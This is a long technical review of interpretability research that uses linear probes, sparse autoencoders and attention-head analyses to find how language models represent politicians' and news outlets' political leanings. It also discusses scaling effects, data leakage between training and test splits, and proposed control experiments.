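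Tam then used sparse autoencoders to find out what the partisan direction consists of. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, here 64 out of 32,768. At layer 18, a probe on these features reached an AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.935 for the original activations, but at the last layer both reached about 0.94. Tam infers that partisanship is at first spread over many directions and later concentrated in fewer features. Alternatively, partisanship may account for only a small part of the variation at layer 18, so an autoencoder limited to 64 features uses most of them for other things.

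Five of the ten most heavily weighted features at layer 18 had recognisable political content. One was most active on attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy. All 30 of its top tweets came from Republicans. Another responded to voting rights and the defence of democracy, and all 30 of its top tweets came from Democrats. A third feature in the top ten responded to heated language from both parties, and its top tweets were split 16–14 between them.

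In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam labels the first of these features anti-Biden rhetoric. That suggests the probe partly detects which party is attacking the president, and this changes with elections. Training on tweets from before January 2021 and testing on later ones would show how much of the AUC depends on who is president.

### Why 64.4% and 0.935 are not comparable

When Tam asked the model directly for the party of each tweet's author, it was right 64.4% of the time. Unlike AUC, accuracy depends on the cut-off between the two answers. If the model gave every Republican tweet a 30–40% probability of being Republican and every Democratic tweet a 10–20% probability, it would rank every Republican tweet above every Democratic one, for an AUC of 1. But it would always answer "Democrat", so if there were equal numbers of tweets from each party, it would be right only half the time.

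A rough conversion puts both results on one scale. If the probe's scores follow normal distributions of equal width for two equally large groups, then

accuracy at the best cut-off = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC)/√2)

and an AUC of 0.935 corresponds to about 86%. The published averages and spreads of the two parties' scores give about 83% instead. On these estimates, the gap between the probe and the direct answers is around 20 percentage points. It is still large, though not as large as 64 against 94.

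Tweets without political content lower the probe's AUC as well as the accuracy of the answers. Tam also argues that they do not count against the probe, which can give them scores near the middle, but AUC includes pairs in which neither tweet contains a clue. If a share q of each party's tweets contains no clue, and the probe is perfect on all the others, its AUC is 1 − q²/2. An AUC of 0.935 then means that q is at most 0.36. Someone who guessed on that 36% and got the rest right would be 82% accurate, so tweets without clues cannot alone explain an accuracy of 64.4%.

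This leaves two main explanations. The model may represent partisan cues that its answers don't reflect, as Tam believes. Or the probe may rely on clues to a tweet's author, which it could link to a party only because its training data included other tweets by the same person.

### One author in both training and test data

The second explanation is possible because Tam describes five-fold cross-validation but doesn't mention grouping tweets by author. Even if the tweets came from 1,000 members, each would have written about 190 on average. If the folds were random, even an author with only ten tweets would have about a one in two million chance of all ten landing in the same fold. Almost every test tweet would then have others by the same author in the training data.

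The probe can classify a tweet using clues about its author instead of its ideology. For example, if the training data includes several of Senator Rand Paul's yearly "Happy Festivus" tweets, the probe can learn to associate Festivus with Republicans and classify the next one correctly. Home states, local newspapers and personal hashtags can also reveal the party, since an author's party almost never changes. The AUC is 0.935 with cross-validation and 0.945 without, but this small difference doesn't rule out the problem because it measures only how much the probe overfits to individual tweets.

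Holding out whole authors would remove most of the problem. Holding out whole states would be stricter, because two senators from the same state often share a party and both mention the state frequently. Either test would probably lower the plateau, by an unknown amount. The shape of the curve is more reliable than the plateau's height because every layer is tested on the same folds, although deeper layers might also be better at identifying authors. The lawmaker probes don't have this problem because each person contributes only one prompt.

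### Political statements on matched topics

A third kind of data gives a similar profile. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) took 970 news headlines from AllSides and had GPT-4o write left-leaning and right-leaning statements about them. The statements cover four dimensions: economic (equality or market), diplomatic (globe or nation), civil (liberty or authority) and social (progress or tradition). The team trained probes on the last token at every layer of eight models to tell left from right.

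In Llama 3 8B, accuracy improved markedly from the fifth layer on and was high from the middle layers. In plots of the activations for economic statements, the two sides almost overlap in early layers and are clearly separated in later ones. Results for the other models were similar, and the separation was clearer in the 8-billion-parameter Llama than in the 3-billion one.

A layer profile depends on how the prompt ends as well as on the model. Hu and colleagues added "The leaning is" to the end of each statement, which helped more than the other two additions they tested. The phrase leads the model to output a label, so activations at its last word are more likely to contain the leaning than activations at the end of an ordinary sentence.

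The results on matched statements also help to explain why the mean-difference direction performed poorly on tweets, where its AUC was only 0.715 at layer 18. As discussed in the section on fitting probes, the difference between party averages may pick up topics. In the matched statements, both sides discuss the same headlines, so topics should largely cancel out. The mean-difference direction did much better there, with a best-layer accuracy of 92% in Llama 3 8B, averaged over the four dimensions, compared with 96% for trained probes. Topics don't fully explain its weakness, because in the 1-billion-parameter model it reached only 75% on the matched statements, compared with 93% for trained probes.

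High accuracy at a layer doesn't guarantee that the model separates political concepts there. In Llama 3 8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing position, had a 0.85 correlation with the direction for civil authority, a right-wing one, at layer 8, but a correlation of −0.17 at layer 28. Hu and colleagues interpret this change as the model separating the concepts with depth. They took these directions from the main axis of variation between paired statements, the least accurate of their three methods, so the 0.85 may partly reflect something non-political that the statements share.

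### The same heads across four Congresses

The layer profile changed little when Nourji tested different sets of politicians. Nourji repeated the lawmaker experiment on the 106th to 108th Congresses (1999–2005), changing the year in the prompt to match, and compared the results with those for the 116th. Each experiment gives one correlation per head, or 1,024 for the Llama models and 784 for Qwen-2.5, which has 28 layers of 28 heads. For every model, the Spearman correlation between the per-head results for each earlier Congress and those for the 116th was 0.95 to 0.99.

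Some of this stability comes from members such as Mitch McConnell and Nancy Pelosi, who served in all four Congresses. More of it probably comes from the broad contrast between good and bad layers. Suppose the heads fall into k equally large bands of quality, the bands are the same for both Congresses, and the order within each band is random. The correlation between the two rankings is then

ρ = 1 − 1/k²

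If two rankings divide the heads into the same two equal bands, such as early and late layers, but order them randomly within each band, their expected rank correlation is about 0.75. With five bands it is 0.96, and with ten it is 0.99. Correlations as high as Nourji's could therefore arise if the heads only stay in the same five to ten groups. Computing the correlation separately within each layer would show whether individual heads also keep their rank.

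The result also doesn't show that these heads specialise in ideology. Heads that carry general information about US politicians would rank highly for both sets of names, and might predict a politician's age or home state equally well. Ranking the heads by how well they predict age or home state would test this. The lower correlations with Nourji's letter-reversal prompt (0.62 at most) show that changing the prompt matters far more than changing the Congress.

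### How information gets from the name to the last word

Research on how language models recall facts may explain why the middle layers do best. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) describes two main stages in how models complete prompts that name a subject and call for one of its attributes. The model first adds information about many of the subject's attributes to the vectors at the subject's tokens. Attention then extracts the relevant attribute and moves it to the last token, where the model predicts the next word.

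To test whether extraction depends on enrichment, the researchers replaced the vectors at the subject's tokens with less enriched versions from earlier layers. In GPT-2, this reduced successful extractions by up to 50%. When the correct attribute ranked first among all vocabulary tokens in attention's output, it ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector. Attention had therefore selected that attribute from many others instead of copying the most prominent one.

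*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identified "subject heads", which attend mainly to the subject and extract its attributes, whether or not they are relevant to the prompt. This is why the model's top predictions include wrong attributes of the right subject.

On this account, early layers combine the tokens of "Rand Paul" and add what the model has learned about the senator, such as his party, state and reputation. From about layer 10, heads at the word "that" copy some of this information from the enriched vectors. Some heads would do this even when the task is unrelated to politics, which would explain why probes still work on the letter-reversal prompt. Heads that respond to the request for a political statement would copy more, which is consistent with the better results on the political prompt.

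This is a plausible account, but the head maps don't test it, because Kim and colleagues and Nourji probed only the last token. It makes three predictions that a researcher could check:

- A residual-stream probe at the last token of the name should become accurate several layers before one at "that".
- The most predictive heads in layers 10 to 20 should attend strongly to the name.
- Blocking attention from all later tokens to the name should reduce the probe at "that" to chance.

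Entity recall also can't be the whole explanation. Probes on the tweets and on GPT-4o's statements improve at similar depths, even though neither kind of text comes with the name of a politician whose position the model could recall. For these texts, the model has to combine the words themselves. In all three cases, the relevant information starts out at earlier tokens, and the model needs several layers to process it and move it to the end of the input.

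### The best layer for a probe is not always the one the model relies on

Tam chose layer 18 for interventions, although the probe was most accurate at the last layer. No later layer can process the information in the last layer, so any influence of partisanship on what the model writes mostly arises earlier. By layer 18 the direction was stable, and many layers remained to act on a change. Layer 14 seemed too early because the representation had only begun to stabilize.

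The same problem affects the head maps. Head 5 in layer 26 is among the ten best in both Llama-2 and Vicuna, but it may only reflect information that the model has already used. Kim and colleagues found that changing heads in layers 1 to 21 of Llama-2 affected the slant of its text, but changing heads in layers 22 to 32 had almost no effect. A head that affects one task may also not affect another. In Zhang's thesis, changing the most predictive heads shifted how models labelled the bias of statements but did not reliably change simulated votes.

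Researchers who only want accurate scores can use the layer or attention heads with the best validation results, even late ones. To learn where the model uses ideology, they should use the probe results to pick candidates, starting where performance begins to rise, and then test those candidates by intervention.

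## Comparing models of different sizes

Nobody appears to have published a probe for politicians' ideology scores on a model with more than 8 billion parameters, the learned numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size. There is therefore no curve showing how accuracy changes as models grow. Kim and colleagues warn that their results for 7-billion-parameter models may not hold for larger ones, and Nourji leaves the same question open. Larger models were available to both, including the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, but its weights take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, ten times as much as those of the 7-billion-parameter version.

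Other studies compare more models on political material, but they don't measure how well the models represent politicians' positions. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) gave a political questionnaire in 14 languages to seven models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Within each family, the larger models gave more left-libertarian answers in most languages. The questionnaire measures the opinions a model expresses, and a model could lean further left without representing senators' positions any better. Hu and colleagues probed eight open models, but their probes classify written statements as left or right, so the models don't have to recall anything about a person.

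### The replication on Gemma-2-2b

The only lawmaker probe on a clearly smaller model is a replication on Google's Gemma-2-2b, which has 2.6 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues report that this model also represents ideology linearly in its middle layers. They support this with a heat map of the attention heads' correlations but don't give the best head's correlation as a number.

The map's layer axis runs to 32, but *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) lists Gemma-2-2b as having only 26 layers of 8 heads, so either the axis is wrong or the map shows a different model. Until someone reruns the experiment, the map is weak evidence that a 2-billion-parameter model carries the ideological signal, and it can't show how much accuracy such a model loses.

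### Three models of similar size

Across four Congresses, the best heads in Nourji's three models reached these correlations:

| Congress | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116th (2019–2021) | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| 108th (2003–2005) | 0.839 | 0.870 | 0.809 |
| 107th (2001–2003) | 0.830 | 0.866 | 0.798 |
| 106th (1999–2001) | 0.828 | 0.874 | 0.813 |

Llama-3.1 ranks first and Qwen last every time, 0.048 to 0.068 apart. That gap is several times the standard error of about 0.01, but the three earlier Congresses share many members, so they aren't three independent tests. Probe width cannot explain the gap, because all three models have heads of 128 numbers. Model size probably doesn't explain it either, since Qwen and Llama-2 are almost the same size but differ by 0.015 to 0.032.

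More plausible causes are how much text about US politics the developers included in the training data, when that data ends, and how they tuned the model for conversation. The models differ in all of these at once, so the comparison cannot isolate any one cause. The models' results differ even more for European legislators. The ranking also depends on the prompt. When Nourji asked the models to reverse the letters of each name, Llama-2 came first and Llama-3.1 last.

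The scores also don't show why Qwen's probe does worse. If every model separates the parties perfectly, then by the formula ρ = 0.75 + 0.25r, the 0.048 gap for the 116th Congress corresponds to a gap of 0.19 in the within-party correlation r. But the 0.048 gap would also arise if Qwen's probe put about another 3% of members in the wrong party. Only the predictions for individual lawmakers could distinguish these explanations.

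### Places and dates

The closest evidence on model size comes from 2023 and concerns geography and history. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted ridge probes to the residual stream of Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The table gives the R² on held-out names at 60% of each model's depth. The last column, calculated for this report, shows the proportional drop in unexplained variance from the 7B model to the 70B model.

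| Names | 7B | 13B | 70B | Unexplained variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 25% |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 32% |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 18% |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 23% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 46% |
| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 42% |

R² rises with size in every row. The New York data are the most relevant to Congress, because they consist largely of obscure places such as schools and bridges, and many House members are obscure outside their districts. Gurnee and Tegmark stress that the largest model has its greatest relative advantage on New York, where R² rises by 64%. Measured by the remaining error, however, New York improved the least. Nearly all of its gain came between 13B and 70B, so a comparison that stopped at 13B would have shown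 little of it.

The gains from larger models mostly disappeared when the probe was tested on places from a region left out of its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time and measured error as the share of all places that lay closer to the true location than the prediction did. Random guessing would give 0.5. The error was 0.170 at 7B, 0.156 at 13B and 0.164 at 70B, with no clear trend. Larger models did somewhat better on left-out decades and years. A similar test for Congress would train the probe on members of one party and use it to rank members of the other.

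Gurnee and Tegmark also probed Pythia, a family of research models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Probe accuracy again rose with model size, but it was much lower than for Llama-2. The researchers suspect this is because Pythia was trained on much less text (300 billion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama-2).

### Newer results on other properties

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, studied size much more systematically, with 20 models from five families and up to a million labels per task. In the task nearest to this one, a probe tells true statements about people and things from false ones, such as which army someone served in. Political party is one of the 37 kinds of fact. With a million labels, the error, defined as 1 − AUC, fell from 0.18 in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 0.056 in the 72-billion one. It closely followed a power law,

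error = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of size therefore cuts the error by about 14%.

The other families also followed power laws, but with different slopes. Doubling model size cut the error by 24% in Qwen3.5, 21% in Gemma-4, 11% in OLMo-3 and 7% in Ministral-3. A curve drawn through models from several families would therefore mix the effect of size with the effect of family. Adding Gemma-2-2b to the three 7B models creates the same problem.

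In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) report the experiment closest in design to the lawmaker study. They also used a rank correlation and a small dataset, 500 problems per task, and probed 60 models. For competition mathematics, with difficulty scores based on human results, the correlation rose from 0.82 to 0.89 with model size. For school mathematics, with scores based on the success rates of language models, size helped little and the best probe reached only 0.58. They call the trend for competition problems a strong power law, but model size accounts for only 40% of the variation between models (on a log scale).

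Probe accuracy sometimes levels off at a small model size. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether probes can recover an association set up within the prompt. Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters stayed near chance, while those with a billion or more all ended at similar accuracies, between 0.65 and 0.71. The prompt supplies the information in that task, whereas a model has to learn a lawmaker's ideology during training, so probe accuracy for ideology is more likely to keep improving with size, as it did for the New York places.

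### How the comparison can mislead

A larger model can score higher simply because its probes need fewer examples. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model needed 8,200 labels to cover half the distance from guessing to its best possible error, and the largest needed 240. Wu and Wei fit this with

error = E + (0.5 − E) × 3,400/(3,400 + D√N)

where D is the number of labels and E is the error with unlimited labels, given by the power law above. Putting in 276 labels, the size of a training half in the lawmaker study, gives these values:

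| Labels | Error at 7B | Error at 70B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 276 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Unlimited | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The benefit of model size appears almost three times as large with few labels as with unlimited labels. The exact numbers don't apply to lawmakers, because this probe reads every layer at every token and has about 100,000 weights for a 7B model, whereas a head probe has 128. But 552 lawmakers are few enough for the same effect to appear.

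Wider activations can put the larger model at a disadvantage because its probes could overfit more. A residual-stream probe has about 15 weights per training lawmaker in Llama-2-7B and would have about 30 in Llama-2-70B, where the stream has 8,192 numbers. Probes on individual attention heads avoid this problem because each head has 128 numbers in both models. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) reports that Llama-2-70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, and 8,192 divided by 64 is 128.

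Larger models have more heads to choose from, with 208 in Gemma-2-2b, 1,024 in Llama-2-7B and 5,120 in Llama-2-70B. With shuffled scores, the best head in these models would reach a correlation of roughly 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16 by luck. Luck matters less with real scores. Even if all heads were equally good and their errors were independent, going from 1,024 to 5,120 heads would raise the best correlation by only about 0.005. However, heads also differ in quality, and a larger collection is more likely to include an exceptionally good one, even if the model as a whole contains no more information about lawmakers. Choosing the head on separate data removes the effect of luck but not this advantage.

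Even a large improvement within parties would raise the overall correlation only slightly. Scores are already close to the 0.866 that party alone can give, and raising the within-party correlation from 0.4 to 0.6 would lift ρ only from 0.85 to 0.90. Lugoloobi and Russell found that for competition mathematics, the gap to a perfect correlation shrinks with model size N in proportion to N^(−0.045). If lawmaker probes improved at the same rate, making Llama-2 ten times larger would raise its correlation from 0.854 to 0.868. That gain is less than a third of the difference between Llama-3.1 and Qwen.

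### A fair test

A fair test should compare several sizes from one family with the same training data and recipe. Qwen2.5 is a good candidate because it has seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Nourji has already tested one of them. A second family, such as Gemma-4, would show whether the trend is specific to Qwen. The older Gemma 2 is less suitable because Google trained its two smaller models to imitate a larger one. Its nominal sizes are also misleading because vocabulary embeddings make up 23% of the 2B model's parameters but only 4% of the 27B model's, by the counts in *Gemma 2* (2024).

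The probe should have the same number of weights at every model size. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) did this in *What are They Thinking?* by computing principal components on separate text and keeping a fixed number of them. They trained probes to detect whether a passage expresses ambition. With 80 weights at the last layer, accuracy was 88% for Llama-3-8B, 86% for Gemma-2-2B and 85% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. With full-width probes, it was 92%, 90% and 89%. Llama's lead over Qwen was 3 points in both cases, so it did not come from having more probe weights. Model size may matter little here because the words themselves reveal ambition. In Llama-3-8B, an average of the tokens' starting vectors, before any layer had processed them, gave 87% accuracy.

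For lawmakers, a researcher could compute the components on the names of politicians outside the dataset and test probes with 20, 50 and 100 components, since a larger model may spread the same information over more directions. The researcher should choose the layer and λ separately for each model, using only training data. To compare attention heads, the researcher could repeatedly draw the same number of heads at random from each model and average the best score from each draw.

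The main result should be the correlation within each party, measured with probes trained on different numbers of lawmakers, say 100, 200 and 400. If the gap between a small and a large model closes as lawmakers are added, the large model's activations were mainly easier to learn from. If the gap stays, the large model's activations probably contain more information about the lawmakers' positions. Testing at least one other political prompt would guard against the kind of reversal that occurred with the letter-reversal task.

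Researchers also need to group the lawmakers by how often they appear in text. Wikipedia page views, which Gurnee and Tegmark used to exclude obscure places, are a rough substitute for the number of mentions. Counting each lawmaker's mentions directly is better, and this is possible for OLMo-3, which comes in 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions, because its developers publish the training data.

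If larger models do better mainly because they know more about obscure people, the within-party correlation should rise most for the least-mentioned third and hardly at all for senators as famous as Bernie Sanders or Mitch McConnell. Splitting 552 people by party and then into thirds by how often they are mentioned leaves about 90 in each group, and a correlation of 0.4 in a group that small has a standard error of about 0.09. Adding members of other Congresses would reduce that error.

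## Applying a lawmaker probe to news outlets

Kim and colleagues also applied their lawmaker probes, trained only on members of Congress, to the names of news outlets. In Llama-2, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.798 with published slant ratings. This is good evidence that the model places politicians and outlets on related left–right scales. It doesn't show whether an outlet's position in the model comes from its coverage, its reputation or the words in its name.

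### The transfer test

The test has four steps:

1. Take the Ad Fontes Media bias scores of the 400 most popular US outlets and rescale them to run from −1 (left) to +1 (right), like DW-NOMINATE.
2. Give the model one prompt per outlet. The user's turn asks for a statement from a US news source, and the assistant's turn begins "[OUTLET] reported that".
3. Record the activations of the 32 attention heads that best predicted lawmakers' scores.
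4. Apply each head's existing weights, average the 32 predictions and compute their Spearman correlation with the ratings.

The prompt ends in "that", like the one for lawmakers, but it contains the name only once and no year.

| Model | ρ for lawmakers (32 heads) | ρ for outlets (32 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.870 | 0.798 |
| Mistral | 0.864 | 0.764 |
| Vicuna | 0.885 | 0.720 |

If predictions and ratings roughly follow a joint normal distribution, a ρ of 0.798 means that the probe puts two randomly chosen outlets in the right order about 80% of the time, compared with about 76% for Vicuna's ρ of 0.720.

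Vicuna has the best result for lawmakers and the worst for outlets. This may be because more of its best heads are in late layers, where activations may depend more on the exact prompt. Repeating the test with only heads from layers 11 to 18 would check this.

The paper is inconsistent about its result for US news media. The main text reports 0.798 for Llama-2, but an appendix on foreign parties gives 0.765 alongside Llama-2's 0.870 for lawmakers. The appendix figure is closest to Mistral's. Kim and colleagues don't explain the difference, which is too small to affect the conclusions.

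### Why it matters that the probe never saw an outlet's rating

A probe fitted to the 400 outlets could use any feature that correlates with slant among them, such as whether an outlet is a podcast or a city newspaper. The lawmaker probe can use only features that also helped predict the scores of members of Congress, and the type of outlet is not one of them. Kim and colleagues also chose the heads and the ridge penalty using only the lawmaker data, so this selection did not inflate the results for outlets.

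The test also makes it less likely that the lawmaker probe only reads out memorised DW-NOMINATE scores. Outlets have no such scores, so a probe that did this would fail on them. The model may still have memorised outlet ratings, because Ad Fontes and its competitors publish them online. But the lawmaker probe could pick these up only if the model stored them in a similar way to politicians' positions.

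It is less clear how large a correlation could arise by chance. With 400 outlets, the correlation for an unrelated ranking has a standard error of 0.05. But if the outlets' activations differ mainly along a single left–right line, even a random direction could produce a fairly strong correlation, positive or negative. A researcher could measure the correlations that arise by chance by repeatedly shuffling the lawmakers' scores, refitting the probes and applying them to the outlets.

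The transferred probe may have the same problem as the original and sort outlets only by the party they are associated with. As with lawmakers, a predictor based only on which half of the ranking each outlet falls in would reach a ρ of 0.866, higher than any of the three models.

The published correlation (ρ = 0.798) doesn't show how well the probe orders outlets on the same side. The correlation within each half would be only 0.19 if the probe separated the two halves perfectly, but about 0.6 if its errors were spread evenly along the scale. The actual figure could be computed directly from the predictions. Training one probe on Democrats only and another on Republicans only, then applying both to outlets, would show whether distinctions finer than party also transfer.

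### Predictions span a narrower range than ratings

In Kim and colleagues' plots, the ratings run from −1 to 1, but the predictions stay within about ±0.6. Vicuna's lie roughly between −0.2 and 0.4. Spearman's correlation ignores this because it compares only the order of the outlets. Five invented outlets show how much it can miss:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | −0.80 | −0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
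| Prediction | −0.14 | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

The predictions put the outlets in the correct order, so ρ is 1. But each prediction is 0.1 plus 0.3 times the rating, so R² is only 0.48. Outlet A is rated far to the left, yet its prediction would suit a very moderate Democrat. Outlet C is rated exactly in the middle, but its prediction is slightly conservative. To turn such predictions into ratings, a user would have to fit a line on outlets with known ratings.

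The narrow range may just reflect different units, since an outlet rated +1 isn't necessarily equivalent to a senator at +1. It could also mean that the model represents outlets' slant along a somewhat different direction from lawmakers' ideology. If the cosine between the two directions were 0.5, the probe would measure half of each outlet's slant. It would still rank the outlets correctly, as long as nothing else in the activations interfered.

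This possibility weakens an argument in Zhang's thesis, which applies a lawmaker probe to statements and images rather than outlets. Zhang argues that such transfer shows that politicians' identity, party and ideology share a single dimension. But the directions only need to overlap for a probe to transfer; they need not be the same. Fitting a second probe to outlets and applying it to lawmakers would be a useful check, especially if the results included how much the predictions shrink when each probe is applied to the other group.

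### Reputation, co-occurrence and names

Several kinds of information could produce the observed order of outlets.

The training data contain many descriptions of Fox News as conservative, so the model may simply have learned the outlet's reputation. Reputation can also affect how a model judges content. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2025), a model that classified the ideology of YouTube videos changed its answer for some of them when the prompt also named the source.

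**Co-occurrence with politicians.** A model may represent an outlet similarly to Republicans if they often appear together in text, even if nobody calls the outlet conservative. When Tam pushed Llama 3.1's activations in the Republican direction, the model answered a question about the American Dream with an episode of *The Federalist Radio Hour*, which suggests that it links outlets to parties. This one output doesn't show whether the link comes from co-occurrence or reputation.

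Unlike politicians, some news outlets have their politics in their names, such as *The American Conservative* and *The Progressive*. Place names may also matter. When Tam asked where in the US to move, steering the model to the left produced cities such as Portland and Seattle, and steering it to the right produced Oklahoma City and Tulsa. So a probe might place *The Seattle Times* on the left because of the city.

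The wording of news articles, without outlets' names or reputations, contains enough information to order outlets roughly by political leaning. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) collected two sets of 1,000 two-word phrases, one typical of Democrats in Congress and one typical of Republicans. The balance between the two sets in a million articles from 48 outlets had a correlation of 0.80 with AllSides's ratings. A language model that had learned how each outlet writes could also use wording to order them roughly.

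These explanations make different predictions, so a few controls could separate them:

| Control | Informative result |
|---|---|
| Invented outlets, such as "The Tulsa Conservative" and "The Seattle Progressive" | If predictions follow the words, names alone can produce slant |
| A prompt to reverse the letters of the outlet's name | If the order survives, the model retrieves the slant even when the task has nothing to do with news |
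| Counts of how often each outlet appears near politicians of each party in a public training dataset | If predictions follow these counts among outlets with the same rating, co-occurrence contributes |
| Outlets whose reputation differs from how readers judge their articles without seeing the source | Predictions should follow either the reputation or the articles |

The second control copies Nourji's letter-reversal test for lawmakers, but it should keep the original lawmaker probe instead of training new ones.

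The counts in the third control need a correction for the amount of text from each side. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) matched politically slanted documents in pre-training data to news outlets, and 80% to 86% of the matched documents came from left-leaning outlets. Each outlet's share of Republican mentions is therefore more informative than the raw count.

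Changes over time could also help separate an outlet's reputation from its coverage. Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026), in *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, estimated the slant of more than nine million newspaper articles from 2013 to 2018. *USA Today* was similar in slant to *The Washington Post* in 2013, but to *The Wall Street Journal* after the 2016 election. A researcher could add a year to the outlet prompt and test whether the probe's predictions follow these shifts. If the probe reflected only a fixed reputation, its predictions would be nearly the same every year.

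### Asking models to rate outlets

Asking a model directly is a simpler way to find out what it associates with an outlet. In *LLMs Left, right, and center*, Hernandes and Corsi (2024) gave GPT-4 the web addresses of 5,877 news sources and asked it to rate each one on a seven-point scale from far left to far right, with the option to decline. Its ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with those of Media Bias Fact Check.

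GPT-4 did not rate about two thirds of the sources, so the correlation presumably describes only the remaining 2,000 or so. It more often gave no rating for unpopular sites and those Media Bias Fact Check considers centrist. Leaving out centrist sources tends to raise a correlation because they are the hardest to place on one side.

The correlation was also much lower within parts of the scale. It was 0.61 among sources in the centre or just to either side of it, 0.43 among those further right and only 0.12 among those further left. The last two groups each contain just two grades, such as "left" and "far left", which limits how informative their correlations are. Still, as with the lawmakers, the probe separated the two sides well but was less accurate at ordering those within each side.

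Hernandes and Corsi also divided the sites into four groups by popularity. The correlation was 0.64 in the least popular group and peaked at 0.91 in the second most popular. It fell to 0.77 in the most popular group, possibly because the training data contain conflicting views of famous outlets. For instance, GPT-4 rated *The Economist* centre-right, while Media Bias Fact Check rates it centre and AllSides and Ad Fontes rate it slightly left of centre.

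More recently, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) tested several models, including some from two of the families that Kim and colleagues probed. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, they gave the models only an outlet's web domain and compared the answers with Media Bias Fact Check's labels.

| Model | Accuracy, three classes | Accuracy, five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common class | 43% | 26% |
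| Llama-2 7B | 87% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 87% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54% | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87% | 51% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64% | 50% |

On these figures, Llama-2 usually classifies an outlet correctly as left, centre or right, but is poor at distinguishing how far left or right it is. In the five-class version, it correctly classified only 15% of the centre-left outlets and 16% of the centre-right ones. However, Mistral's share of correct classifications is identical to Llama-2's in all five classes, which is very unlikely for two separately trained models, so one of the two rows may be a mistake.

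Mujahid and colleagues then gave the models summaries of five articles from each outlet along with its name. In the three-class task, accuracy fell from 87% to 42% for Llama-2 and from 87% to 75% for Llama 3 70B, but rose from 64% to 73% for GPT-3.5. If these drops are real, the two Llama models predict an outlet's slant better from its name than from its articles, which fits the reputation explanation.

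The probe can't yet be compared directly with prompting because the studies use different outlets, raters and measures. The most useful experiment would be to ask Llama-2 to rate Kim and colleagues' 400 outlets on a numerical scale and compute the same Spearman correlation. If the correlation were as high as the probe's, there would be little reason to use activations just to rate outlets, though the probe would still be useful for studying how the model represents them.

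### When a model learns the outlet instead of its slant

There seems to be no published linear probe trained to predict outlet ratings from a language model's activations, so it is unclear how much accuracy a probe loses by being trained on lawmakers instead of outlets. The closest studies train text classifiers on articles or tweets. These classifiers can rely on clues to the outlet, such as its house style, just as a probe on lawmakers' tweets can rely on clues to the author.

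*We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020) warned that classifiers would probably learn to identify an article's source instead of its ideology. It therefore tested on 1,200 articles from 12 outlets and removed all other articles by those outlets from the training data. *Inference of Media Bias and Content Quality Using Natural-Language Processing* (2022) predicted Ad Fontes scores from the tweets of 65 outlets. Every method did better when tweets from the same outlet could appear in both training and test data than when whole outlets were held out.

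Boxell and colleagues measured the size of this effect in a newer text model. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on 182,538 articles that politicians had shared on Twitter, to predict whether a Democrat or a Republican had shared each one. They then compared two ways of splitting the articles, using five splits for each.

| Measure | Same outlets in training and test data | Whole outlets held out |
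|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (average over the two parties) | 83.1% | 76.9% |
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Holding out whole outlets raises the share of Republican–Democrat pairs ranked in the wrong order from 7% to 11%. With only five splits, neither the difference in accuracy (p = 0.139) nor the difference in AUC (p = 0.054) is significant at the 5% level. Boxell and colleagues point out that the gap could reflect outlet features related to slant, outlet features unrelated to it, or a different mix of articles in the test data. The model still does far better than chance on held-out outlets, so it has learned much more than a list of outlets.

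Journalists who change employers provide another test of whether the model recognises only the outlet. If it did, the measured slant of a journalist's articles would shift by the full difference between the old and new employers. The actual shift was about 77% of that difference, and the 95% confidence interval excluded 100%. Something that stays with the journalist therefore affects the score. It could be ideology, but Boxell and colleagues note that it could also be writing style, sources or area of expertise. Errors in measuring each outlet's preferred slant could also make the shift look smaller than it is.

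Kim and colleagues' test avoids this kind of leakage, because each outlet contributes one prompt and none of the outlets is in the probe's training data. But that prompt only identifies the outlet, so the probe would give the same score even if the outlet's politics had just changed. A text classifier can respond to what the outlet publishes.

### Estimating the slant of an unrated outlet

Suppose the Llama-2 probe places an unrated outlet to the right of 80% of the 400 popular outlets. If the outlet is about as well known as those 400, and the joint normal distribution is a fair approximation, its true rating has an 88% chance of being to the right of the median. Its exact position is much less certain, with a 90% prediction interval running from the 39th percentile, slightly left of the median, to the 95th, far to the right.

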